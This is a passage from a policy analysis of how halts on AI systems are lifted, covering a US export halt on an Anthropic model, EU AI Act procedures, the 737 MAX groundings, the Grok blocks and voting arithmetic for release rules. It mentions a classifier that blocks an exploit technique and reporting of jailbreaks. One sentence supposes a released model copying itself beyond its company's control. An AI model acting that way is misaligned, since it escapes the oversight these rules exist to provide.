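Anthropic had shut everything down because it could not tell which users were foreigners. The list in the second letter avoided this problem because Anthropic could tell which organisation held each account, and the annex gave an approved organisation's foreign employees access along with its other staff. So whether a company can block some users and keep serving others depends partly on how the order sorts them. Sorting by organisation is fairly easy for a model with a hundred or so customers, but it would have been much harder for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

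### What the release rested on

Anthropic's technical reason for the release is that it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and these go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

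Anthropic also pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks", according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as reported by Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It agreed to report malicious activity to the government as well, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes early access for government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards), and computing power for government research.

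It is hard to tell whether the new classifier or the promises decided the matter. Anthropic had tested older and weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and said that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, and if CAISI also thought well of the old safeguards, the classifier fixed a fault that hardly mattered, and the promises may have counted for more. According to the administration's account in Axios, Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Both sides had reasons to present events in their own favor, and Anthropic is the source for CAISI's opinion.

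Officials may also have worried about links to China. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* describes concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, and Semafor mentions a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, that officials thought too close to China. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not resolve either concern. Without a stated reason for the halt, nobody outside the talks can say whether the release addressed it.

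The legal basis was doubtful as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the first letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that such remote access is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control remote access, which suggests that many people thought it lacked that power.

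The licensing rules also made an exception harder to get than a full release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that letters like the one of 12 June don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, S&P Global (2026) reports. Lutnick could withdraw the whole order with one letter, but a hospital in Toronto that wanted Fable 5 would have had to apply for a licence, and four departments might have reviewed its application.

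### Asking Washington

No other government could have ended the halt. Britain had imposed no halt that it could lift, so its position was like that of C in the three-authority example under separate release. Downing Street instead asked the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM reports that officials indicated any easing would more likely apply globally. The easing did apply globally for Fable 5, but Mythos 5 came back for American organisations first.

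The European Union also had to seek access through Washington. Anthropic had been in talks to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when the order arrived, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the negotiations with the White House that followed. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so Britain had evidence of its own, but it had no formal part in the decision.

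An American court might have ended the halt. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported on 24 June. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge therefore ruled on whether the department had the power to issue the order, and the department could presumably issue it again.

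Lifting the order did not give everyone access to the model either. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. After 30 June, American law no longer barred the agency, but nothing obliged Anthropic to give it access. A release permits a company to run a system, but it usually cannot make the company serve a particular country.

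### The European Union's way of overruling a halt

Inside the EU, a higher body can sometimes make a country lift its halt. The AI Act covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act. Articles 79 to 83, as adopted in 2024, set out what happens when one of these authorities halts a system.

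Under Article 79, an authority that has reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate it. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The company must apply the correction everywhere in the EU. If the company doesn't, the authority must take provisional measures on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states.

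Those states can then object. If neither a state nor the Commission objects in time, the Act treats the measure as justified, and every other national authority must restrict the system too. Article 81 covers disputes. RGPD's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* gives these time limits, with faster ones for the practices that Article 5 bans outright, such as social scoring:

| Step after the first country's notification | Ordinary breach | Banned practice |
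|---|---|---|
| Other states or the Commission may object | Within 3 months | Within 30 days |
| The Commission decides whether the measure is justified | Within 6 months | Within 60 days |

The Commission consults the national authority and the company before deciding whether the measure is justified. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 81*, all member states must restrict the system if the Commission finds the measure justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the state that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

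Suppose Denmark bans a recruitment tool in 2028 and notifies everyone on 1 March. If nobody objects by 1 June, the other 26 countries have to restrict it as well. If Italy objects on 20 May, they don't have to do anything yet, and the Commission has until 1 September to decide whether to extend the halt to all 27 countries or end it in Denmark.

Italy's objection can only start a process in which the Commission may reopen the Danish market, so even here no country can lower the restriction for another. Under the highest-demand rule, by contrast, only Denmark could lift its halt.

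Silence ends a halt under the FRONTIER Act, but in the EU an ordinary national halt extends to the whole Union if nobody objects within three months. That seems reasonable if the first country has usually investigated carefully. It is riskier if the other 26 countries are short of staff and let the deadline pass without looking at the evidence.

The Commission assesses whether the national measure is justified. If the company accepts the halt and repairs the tool in month eight, Articles 79 to 81 have no separate step for lifting the halt after a repair, and the company may have to persuade each national authority in turn. General EU law on market surveillance may fill part of this gap. The AI Kill Switch Act has much the same weakness, but with one authority instead of 27.

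The other articles deal with related cases:

- Article 80 covers a company that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. If it fails to correct this, the steps for provisional measures and objections apply.
- Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is dangerous anyway. The Commission reviews what the national authority did, but the article sets it no deadline and doesn't spell out that a state must withdraw an unjustified measure.
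- Article 83 covers paperwork, such as a missing CE mark or declaration of conformity. The national authority can restrict the system if the company doesn't put this right, and the article provides for no review by the Commission.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and two of the changes affect these procedures. It added two bans to the original eight, and it delayed the duties on high-risk systems. According to a guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. Article 81 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*. Until the high-risk duties begin, it will probably be used mainly against banned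 practices, on the faster timetable.

The other change gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, as NetLaw's *The EU’s AI Act is already changing* explains. One office both imposes and lifts restrictions on those systems, so there should be no Danish halt for Italy to object to.

The Commission also has authority over general-purpose models such as Fable 5. Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* allows it to request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic's bargain with Lutnick was somewhat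 similar, but Article 93 provides for a formal decision.

The Commission can make a member state withdraw a measure, and it can itself decline to restrict a model, but it has no power over an American order, so it could not have brought Fable 5 back to Europe in June.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have more experience than AI regulators with countries lifting halts separately, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

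China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, but ordered one on 13 March.

| Regulator | Grounded | Released | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software that compares two sensors, rewiring, pilot training, checks on each aircraft |
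| EASA | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Similar changes, after its own review of the flight controls, with a ban on some high-precision approaches |
| China | 11 March 2019 | Directive on 2 December 2021; passenger flights from 13 January 2023 | Approved design changes, adequate pilot training, clear findings about the crashes |

EASA took 70 days longer than the FAA to release the MAX. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until about 26 months after the American release and 13 months after their regulator published the changes it required. As with ENISA and Mythos 5, a long time passed between the legal step and the actual return.

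The FAA's release let the MAX fly again within the United States, where American Airlines resumed flights in December 2020, but it could not open other countries' airspace. A flight from New York to Paris needed permission at both ends, so US airlines could not use the MAX on that route until EASA also agreed. The highest-demand rule therefore applied to each journey separately, and the strictest regulator on a route controlled that route but not domestic flights elsewhere.

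EASA had prepared for a disagreement in April 2019, when no release was in sight, by sending the FAA four conditions of its own: EASA had to approve the design changes itself, complete a broader independent review, be satisfied that investigators understood both accidents, and make sure that crews had adequate training. Before the crashes, foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's judgment of American aircraft. Setting these conditions early made it easier for EASA to explain later why an American release was not enough.

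### The national blocks on Grok

Something similar happened much faster in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users had been generating sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines a few days later.

Each country blocked access at home, but people in other countries could still use the chatbot. None of the three could have switched it off worldwide, because the company and its computers were elsewhere. Users could also get around a block with a virtual private network, software that makes a connection appear to come from another country.

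X changed the product while the blocks were in force. In mid-January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. It also said it would stop users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal. X could thus restrict the service by country or by function, and it did both.

The three countries lifted their blocks on Grok quickly, largely on the basis of promises. Malaysia did so on 23 January, after X added safety measures, and said it would keep watching. The Philippines restored access at about the same time, after xAI promised to fix the image tools. Indonesia had been the first to block Grok and was the last to allow it back, on 1 February. It did so on condition that the company kept its written commitments, and warned that it could block the service again.

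No country's release depended on another's. The blocks covered separate territories, so there were no overlapping restrictions to combine, and Malaysia's release did not restore access for users in Jakarta.

### Does the strictest country rule everywhere?

People who worry about AI regulation sometimes claim that the strictest country sets the rules for the world. To test this, suppose three countries each issue an order that covers only their own territory. The orders demand levels 3, 1 and 0 on the earlier scale, where 3 is off, 1 is no tool use and 0 is normal operation.

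| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level demanded | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Level in force if the company can divide its service | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Level in force if it cannot, and obeys all three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Level in practice once anyone can download the model | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The claim is false for a service the company can divide by country, as the Grok blocks showed. It is true for a service the company cannot divide, but only if the company has to obey the strictest country. A country with a small market, where the company has no staff, money or computers, may be unable to make the company obey, and would then have to block the service through its own internet providers. The company's home country can nearly always make it obey.

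A home country can also write an order that reaches beyond its borders. If X is the home country and its order covers all foreign users, level 3 applies in Y and Z even when the company can sort its users perfectly. The Commerce Department's order shut off Fable 5 in Britain this way. Not every country can halt a model worldwide, and Indonesia, for example, could not have done so.

A company's ability to divide its service also changes over time. Anthropic had hours to do it, but with a few months' warning, a company might record where its business customers' employees work or verify identities for its most capable models. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advises American firms to learn which of their staff could keep using a restricted model, in case a developer can one day offer it to US nationals only. Restricting access this way would limit spillover but reduce privacy. It would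 also make a halt easier to impose on foreigners, because the government's own citizens would no longer notice it.

The claim does not hold for models whose weights anyone can download, because no company can turn off the copies on other people's computers. A country can forbid its residents to use them and order hosting services to remove them, but a determined user needs only one copy from one country that allowed publication. In practice, the most permissive country therefore comes close to setting the level for the rest, unless there are controls on the chips that run the model. Publication is also permanent, and X cannot later restore level 3, so letting a company publish weights deserves a much stricter test than letting it resume a hosted service.

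The June halt shows how this weakens restrictions on hosted models. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against it, arguing that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rivals such as Kimi, which stayed freely available during the halt. Anthropic's tests supported this argument for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They don't show that Kimi could match Mythos 5 in general, and Anthropic claims that no other model finds and exploits vulnerabilities as effectively. A halt may still be worth imposing on a model that is well ahead of anything people can download.

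### Pressure to follow the first release

A country that keeps its halt after others have released will hear complaints from its own businesses. After 26 June, listed American organisations could use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in their software while their European competitors could not. Similarly, an airline with grounded jets loses money every day that its rivals fly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expects American allies to compete for access to powerful models. Those allies pressed for access throughout the halt, and no other government appears to have restricted Fable 5 when it returned.

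The first regulator's release is also evidence that the model is safe, so following it is partly reasonable. Suppose a second regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 3% and will allow a restart only below 1%. It believes that the first regulator releases 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. Hearing of the release should lower its estimate to about 1.3%, which is still too high. If the first regulator released only 10% of dangerous models, the estimate would fall to about 0.3%, and following would be sensible.

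The second regulator needs to know how careful the first one was. EASA could judge this for the MAX because the FAA published the changes it required, and EASA could check them against its own review. The Commerce Department announced that it had evaluated the risk but gave no test that another country could repeat. Governments that welcomed Fable 5 back relied on Anthropic's account, any testing they had done themselves, or trust in Washington.

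The record is mixed on how strong the pressure is. Regulators quickly followed each other in grounding the MAX, and the FAA reversed itself within a day. They were far slower to follow the FAA in lifting the grounding, even though Boeing and its customers badly wanted them to. The three countries that had blocked Grok all released it within about ten days of one another, but they were dealing with the same company and much the same promises, so the similar dates don't prove that any country copied another. Other things being equal, a regulator with its own engineers and published conditions can probably resist the pressure longer.

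A country's halt order could specify what happens when another country releases the system. For example, a release by a named foreign regulator might trigger a new review within, say, 30 days, with access to the evidence behind the foreign decision. The halt would otherwise stay in force. Automatic release would be quicker and would spare a small regulator work it may not be able to do, but it would hand the decision to a foreign official who answers to different voters and may have agreed to the release as part of a bargain over something else.

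## Unanimous and majority release compared

Countries can usually apply their halts separately because each controls its own territory. Authorities that supervise the same model in the same place can't, so they need a rule for how many of them must agree before the model runs again. Requiring more of them to agree reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful retentions, and a designer who can roughly estimate how often authorities make mistakes can calculate both effects.

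### What each rule requires

Majority release requires *k* approvals from *n* authorities, so it becomes unanimous release when *k* equals *n*. When *k* is 1, it becomes any-one release, and a single authority can lift everyone's halts, much as with a shared switch.

Separate release has no fixed *k*, because only the authorities whose halts still stand have to approve. If all *n* have halted the model, it is the same as unanimous release.

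C has no say under separate release, but under the unanimous rule it can block a release by not answering. The two rules may differ less in practice, because C could impose its own halt and then refuse to lift it. But an authority usually needs legal grounds to impose a halt (the AI Kill Switch Act would require a covered incident) and may need none to withhold consent. The choice of rule therefore matters most when C's doubts are too weak to justify a halt, or when C hasn't looked at the case.

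The rules also work on levels. An authority that demands level 2 accepts level 2 and anything stricter, so the model can go down to the lowest level that enough authorities accept:

| Approvals required | Demands (3, 2, 0) | After B drops to 0: (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 |
| Any two | 2 | 0 |
| Any one | 0 | 0 |

A two-of-three rule enforces the median demand, which is B's level 2. If B then lowers its demand to 0, the model returns to normal operation even though A still wants it off.

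If the same calculation governed both halting and release, A could never stop the model alone, since demands of (3, 0, 0) would leave it running. If any authority is to be able to act quickly, its halt has to take effect before the others vote on it. An authority that lost the vote could then impose the same halt again an hour later, so the rule should probably require new evidence for a repeat.

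It also matters whether *k* counts all the listed authorities or only those that vote. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) calculates that if a parliamentary motion needs a majority of all members and a quarter of them are absent, it needs two thirds of those present. If half are absent, everyone present must agree. Likewise, if C's office closes, a two-of-three rule requires both A and B to agree.

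### How often each rule goes wrong

Suppose that each authority approves a release with probability *p* and that they judge independently. The probability that at least *k* of the *n* approve is

P(*k*, *n*, *p*) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of (*n* choose *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where "*n* choose *j*" is the number of ways to pick *j* authorities out of *n*. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use this formula for committees that accept or reject investment projects. It would apply equally to officials whose digital approvals a chip needs before it runs a model. For a dangerous model, the formula gives the probability of a wrongful release. For a safe one, it gives the probability of a correct release, and the remainder is the probability of wrongful retention.

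Say there are three authorities, and each approves a dangerous model with probability 0.1 and refuses a safe one with probability 0.2. Under unanimous release, all three have to make the same mistake before a dangerous model gets out, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. Under a two-of-three rule the figure is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and under any-one release it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The same method gives the figures for safe models:

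| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful retention |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.001 | 0.488 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| Any one | 0.271 | 0.008 |
| A single authority decides alone | 0.100 | 0.200 |

A unanimity rule almost never releases a dangerous model, but it keeps nearly half of safe models off after any given vote. The two-of-three rule is less likely than a single authority to release a dangerous model or keep a safe one off, because two authorities must be wrong to produce either result.

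The figures for separate release depend on how many halts are in force. With one halt, they are the same as for a single authority. With two, wrongful release falls to 0.01 and wrongful retention rises to 0.36. With three, the figures are the same as for unanimous release.

Unanimity keeps safe models off much more often as the number of authorities grows. With five authorities that have the same error rates, it would keep a safe model off 67% of the time. A three-of-five rule would release an unsafe model 0.9% of the time and keep a safe one off 5.8% of the time, and both rates are lower than under two of three. If all 27 EU countries had to approve, a safe model would pass about one vote in 400. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best *k* rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. A law that sensibly requires all three authorities to agree may therefore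 need a different rule once lawmakers add a fourth and a fifth.

There is some evidence that decision rules have these effects. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions at 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks overall and fewer bad ones, but missed more good ones. Authorities that keep a safe AI system halted may never learn that it was safe, whereas fund managers can look up how a rejected stock performed.

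The arithmetic assumes that the authorities make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if all three read the same test report. It also assumes that each votes on its own evidence, whatever the threshold for release. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves that, for people with the same goals, voting on their own evidence is rational only if the threshold is already the best one.

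### Choosing the threshold by cost

To choose between the rules, a designer has to compare the harm from the two mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz put everything relevant into one number, β. In terms of releases, it is

β = (probability of danger × cost of a wrongful release) ÷ (probability of safety × cost of a wrongful retention)

The best rule is the one with the lowest value of β × (wrongful release rate) + (wrongful retention rate).

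In the earlier alarm example, the probability of danger rose to about 4.3%, and a dangerous model left running did 100 times as much harm per day as a safe one kept off. That makes β about 4.5. The expected loss is 0.49 under unanimous release, 0.23 under two-of-three release and 1.23 under any-one release, so two of three is best.

The point at which unanimity takes over comes from what a split vote says about the model. Two approvals and one refusal are 14.2 times likelier for a safe model than for a dangerous one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). Releasing on a split vote is therefore worthwhile only while β is below 14.2. A single approval with two refusals justifies a release only if β is below 0.395. If a wrongful release does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful retention, the ranges are:

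| Probability of danger before the vote | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Release without a vote |
| 0.01% to 0.4% | Any one |
| 0.4% to 12.5% | Two of three |
| 12.5% to 84% | Unanimous |
| Above 84% | No release, even if all three approve |

If the harm were 1,000 times as great instead, β in the example would be 45 and unanimity would be the best rule. Estimates of how bad an AI accident could be may easily differ by a factor of ten, so people could accept the same evidence and arithmetic and still want different rules.

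More accurate authorities make the choice less sensitive to these guesses. If both their error rates fell to a tenth of the figures above, two of three would be best for any β between about 0.04 and 194. Sah and Stiglitz find that when the two error rates are equal, the best rule likewise moves towards a simple majority as the members' judgment improves.

How long each mistake lasts also matters. Suppose a new halt would end a wrongful release within a day, but a wrongful retention would last 90 days until the next vote. Then β in the example drops from 4.5 to 0.05, and any-one release is best. This reasoning only works for harm that stops when the model does. If a released model could copy itself to computers outside the company's control, a new halt the next day would come too late, and a designer should count all the later harm as part of the harm from the release.

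### The same sums for imposing a halt

Suppose any one of five authorities can halt a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly halting a safe one. The chance of a needless halt is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, more than four times the error rate of any single authority. With four independent reviews a year, the chance of at least one needless halt would be about 64%.

Requiring two of the five to agree would cut the probability of a needless halt per review from 0.226 to 0.023, but it would prevent some needed halts. If each authority notices a real danger only half the time, the chance that nobody notices is 3%, while the chance that fewer than two notice is 19%. For a danger that could do great harm within hours, the extra needless halts are probably worth accepting.

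When halting is easy, more of the halted models are safe, so the release rule matters more. Suppose each of the five authorities refuses to release a safe model with probability 0.2. The chance that they halt a safe model and keep it halted after the first release vote is about 15% under unanimous release, 5% under separate release and 1% under a three-of-five rule. The figure for separate release is probably too low, because it assumes that an authority that halted the model by mistake will reconsider it with an open mind.

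### The unilateralist's curse

The needless halts are an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, whoever views it most favourably decides for all of them. The step then happens too often, even if everyone wants the common good and nobody is biased.

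In the model in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", each of *N* people estimates the value *V* of a proposed step, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person wrongly approves a harmful step with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, *p* is 16%. The probability that somebody goes ahead is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

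The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the UN Security Council and a Norse myth with a unanimous release rule. In the myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld.

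If any authority can halt a model and all must agree to release it, the most worried authority decides both when the model is halted and when it is released. Both rules keep the model off, so their effects add up. A designer might want that for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but should choose it deliberately.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act, or to block others, on their own judgment. They describe several ways to do this:

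- People can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, may spread dangerous information and doesn't always end the disagreement.
- They can discount their own view by asking what it would be worth if everyone else's were less extreme. In one version of the model, two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1, where a person deciding alone would act on anything above 0.
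- They can keep their opinions but leave the decision to an institution, a majority vote or even one arbitrary member, such as the tallest.

A majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, so one extreme view can't decide the outcome. In the five-person version of the model, it does almost as well as someone who knows the true value. Under unanimous release, an authority about to withhold the last approval should apply the discount in reverse, judging the release more favorably than its own evidence suggests. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes this point about anyone able to block a project. A regulator seems unlikely to do this, because it risks blame for a wrongful release.

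Critics of the principle point to people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not favour their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that it may have helped in the past mainly because people were too deferential for other reasons. A forum essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession about the historical record.

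Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already, for example when countries negotiate and share information before acting. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three.

### The best-informed objector

The case for majority voting is weaker when the authorities are judging different things. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone estimates the same quantity, so a lone objector is probably mistaken, but an objector with different expertise may well be right.

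Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice and only A, the health regulator, is able to notice. A approves it by mistake with probability 0.1. B and C check for hacking skills and privacy, find nothing unusual, and each approve it with probability 0.8, as they would a safe model. If A alone has imposed a halt, the rules now compare like this, with β at 4.5 as before:

| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful retention | Expected loss |
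|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.65 |
| Unanimous | 0.064 | 0.488 | 0.78 |
| Two of three | 0.672 | 0.104 | 3.13 |

The two-of-three rule was the best when all three authorities could judge the fault, but it is easily the worst when only A can. Its wrongful release rate rises from 0.028 to 0.672 because B and C outvote A. Separate release does best because it leaves the decision to A. Unanimity releases slightly fewer dangerous models than separate release, but only because B and C sometimes refuse at random.

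Authorities may also differ in how well they judge the same question, and a designer could give the better judges more votes. According to *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations*, several studies have proved, under certain assumptions, that the best weights are proportional to the logarithm of each member's odds of being right. If A is right 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1 and its weight is 2.94. If B and C are each right 70% of the time, each has a weight of 0.85, and together they have about 1.69. A should therefore prevail over both, assuming the two possible mistakes are equally harmful and the model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. A simple majority vote would be right 89% of the time, less often than A alone. If A's accuracy were below about 84%, B and C together should outweigh it.

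These weights would be hard to set for AI. Authorities have ruled on too few dangerous models to provide a track record for calculating a figure like 95%, and each agency could reasonably claim to be the expert. Assigning each authority a subject is easier. A law could let the health regulator's objection block release over medical faults and give it an ordinary vote on everything else.

### Hold-outs and blocs

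Authorities also have their own interests, and most of the political argument about unanimity concerns these. One argument for unanimity is that it lets a minority stop a decision that would harm them if it were wrong. If A represents patients and B and C care mainly about economic growth, majority release lets B and C accept a risk that falls on people they don't answer to.

The classic case against requiring unanimity is *Federalist 22*, Alexander Hamilton's December 1787 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton wrote that letting a minority block a majority may at first seem "a remedy" but "is, in reality, a poison", because it makes the larger number submit to the smaller. Under the existing rules, states with about a sixtieth of the country's people, roughly the share of Delaware and Rhode Island combined, had several times stopped Congress from acting. Hamilton compared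 this to the Polish parliament, where a single vote could block action.

An authority with a veto can also demand something in return for its consent. Suppose a company loses $2 million for each day its model is off, and A and B are satisfied. Under unanimous release, C can cost the company $60 million by waiting a month, so it could ask for something unrelated to safety, such as free computing power or a new office in its region. Under a two-of-three rule, the company can ignore C. Separate release also gives C no such power, but A and B could each make similar demands before lifting their own halts.

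The corresponding weakness of majority release is that a bloc can take it over. If B and C answer to the same minister, the minister can end any halt that A imposes. A government that wants a halted model running again could also create two new agencies and give them votes. Authorities with equal votes may also serve very unequal populations. Hamilton objected to counting states equally because a majority of the states might contain only a small minority of the people. The same objection would apply to three national regulators with one vote each if one served 300 million people and the others 5 million each.

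A bloc can also make release harder. Tsebelis describes a parliament of five equal parties in which any three can pass a law. If three of them form a stable coalition and act only together, each gains a veto, and fewer changes are possible than when the parties form a new majority for each vote. Under a three-of-five release rule, three authorities could form a similar bloc, so that release would require all three to agree and the other two would have no influence.

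### More vetoes favour the halt

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo a veto player. He argues that as veto players grow in number or their preferences move further apart, fewer changes are acceptable to all of them, so the status quo tends to survive.

Requiring more authorities to agree on a change favors the status quo. While a model is running, this protects the company because it makes a halt harder to impose. Once the model has been halted, the same authorities can use their vetoes to keep the halt in place. A company that lobbies for a rule requiring every agency to agree before its model can be halted may regret it if the rule also applies to releases.

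Tsebelis claims only that people who like the status quo will want more stability, not that stability is good or bad in itself. His theory therefore can't be used to decide how many vetoes to create, but it does predict that removing vetoes can make the status quo easier to change. EU governments used to decide by unanimity in their main lawmaking council. In 1987 they began to use qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. But the governments that gave up their vetoes also wanted a single market, so the voting rule probably wasn't the only cause.

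A veto player makes no difference if its views fall between those of a strict authority and a lenient one, because it will accept any change they both accept. Tsebelis says that the other two have "absorbed" it. In the earlier arithmetic, each additional approval did lower a safe model's chances, because authorities could misjudge the model, whereas Tsebelis assumes everyone knows what they are voting on. An extra authority with moderate views therefore does little harm unless it has to examine the model itself, in which case it may block a safe one by mistake.

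Whoever drafts the terms of a release also has an advantage. Suppose a model is at level 3, A wants level 2 but would barely accept level 1, and C wants level 0. If both must agree and C makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, C can offer level 1. If A makes the offer instead, A will offer level 2, and C will accept because that is better than leaving the model off.

The number of vetoes would be especially important in treaties to limit AI, because the parties would be countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training AI systems above a certain scale until it is safe to continue. The Executive Council governing the agreement would start with only the United States and China, partly so that few parties have to consent to changes. With two members, a majority is the same as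 unanimity, so either country could keep the limits in place under either rule. If other countries joined, the council would have to choose between letting a majority lift the limits over a member's objection and requiring every member to agree.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that how such limits would end "has received little attention". If a treaty does not say how it ends, international law generally allows the parties to end it if all of them consent, which is unanimous release. Finke rates this rule as only a moderately accurate test of safety, since everyone's consent suggests that the danger has fallen, but the limits may outlast the danger. Finke rates it worse for national sovereignty, and a country that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement.

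None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by single countries. A right to withdraw weakens the power of hold-outs, because no country has to wait for the others, but it also lets one country resume development that endangers all of them. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member could respond if a country outside the treaty started to build one.

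## Shared evidence and strategic voting among authorities

A rule that counts approvals from regulators or treaty council members treats each approval as a separate judgment. That is a mistake if the authorities all relied on the same evidence, or if some approved mainly because they expected the others to. A unanimous release may then be much weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent approvals.

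### One test report behind three approvals

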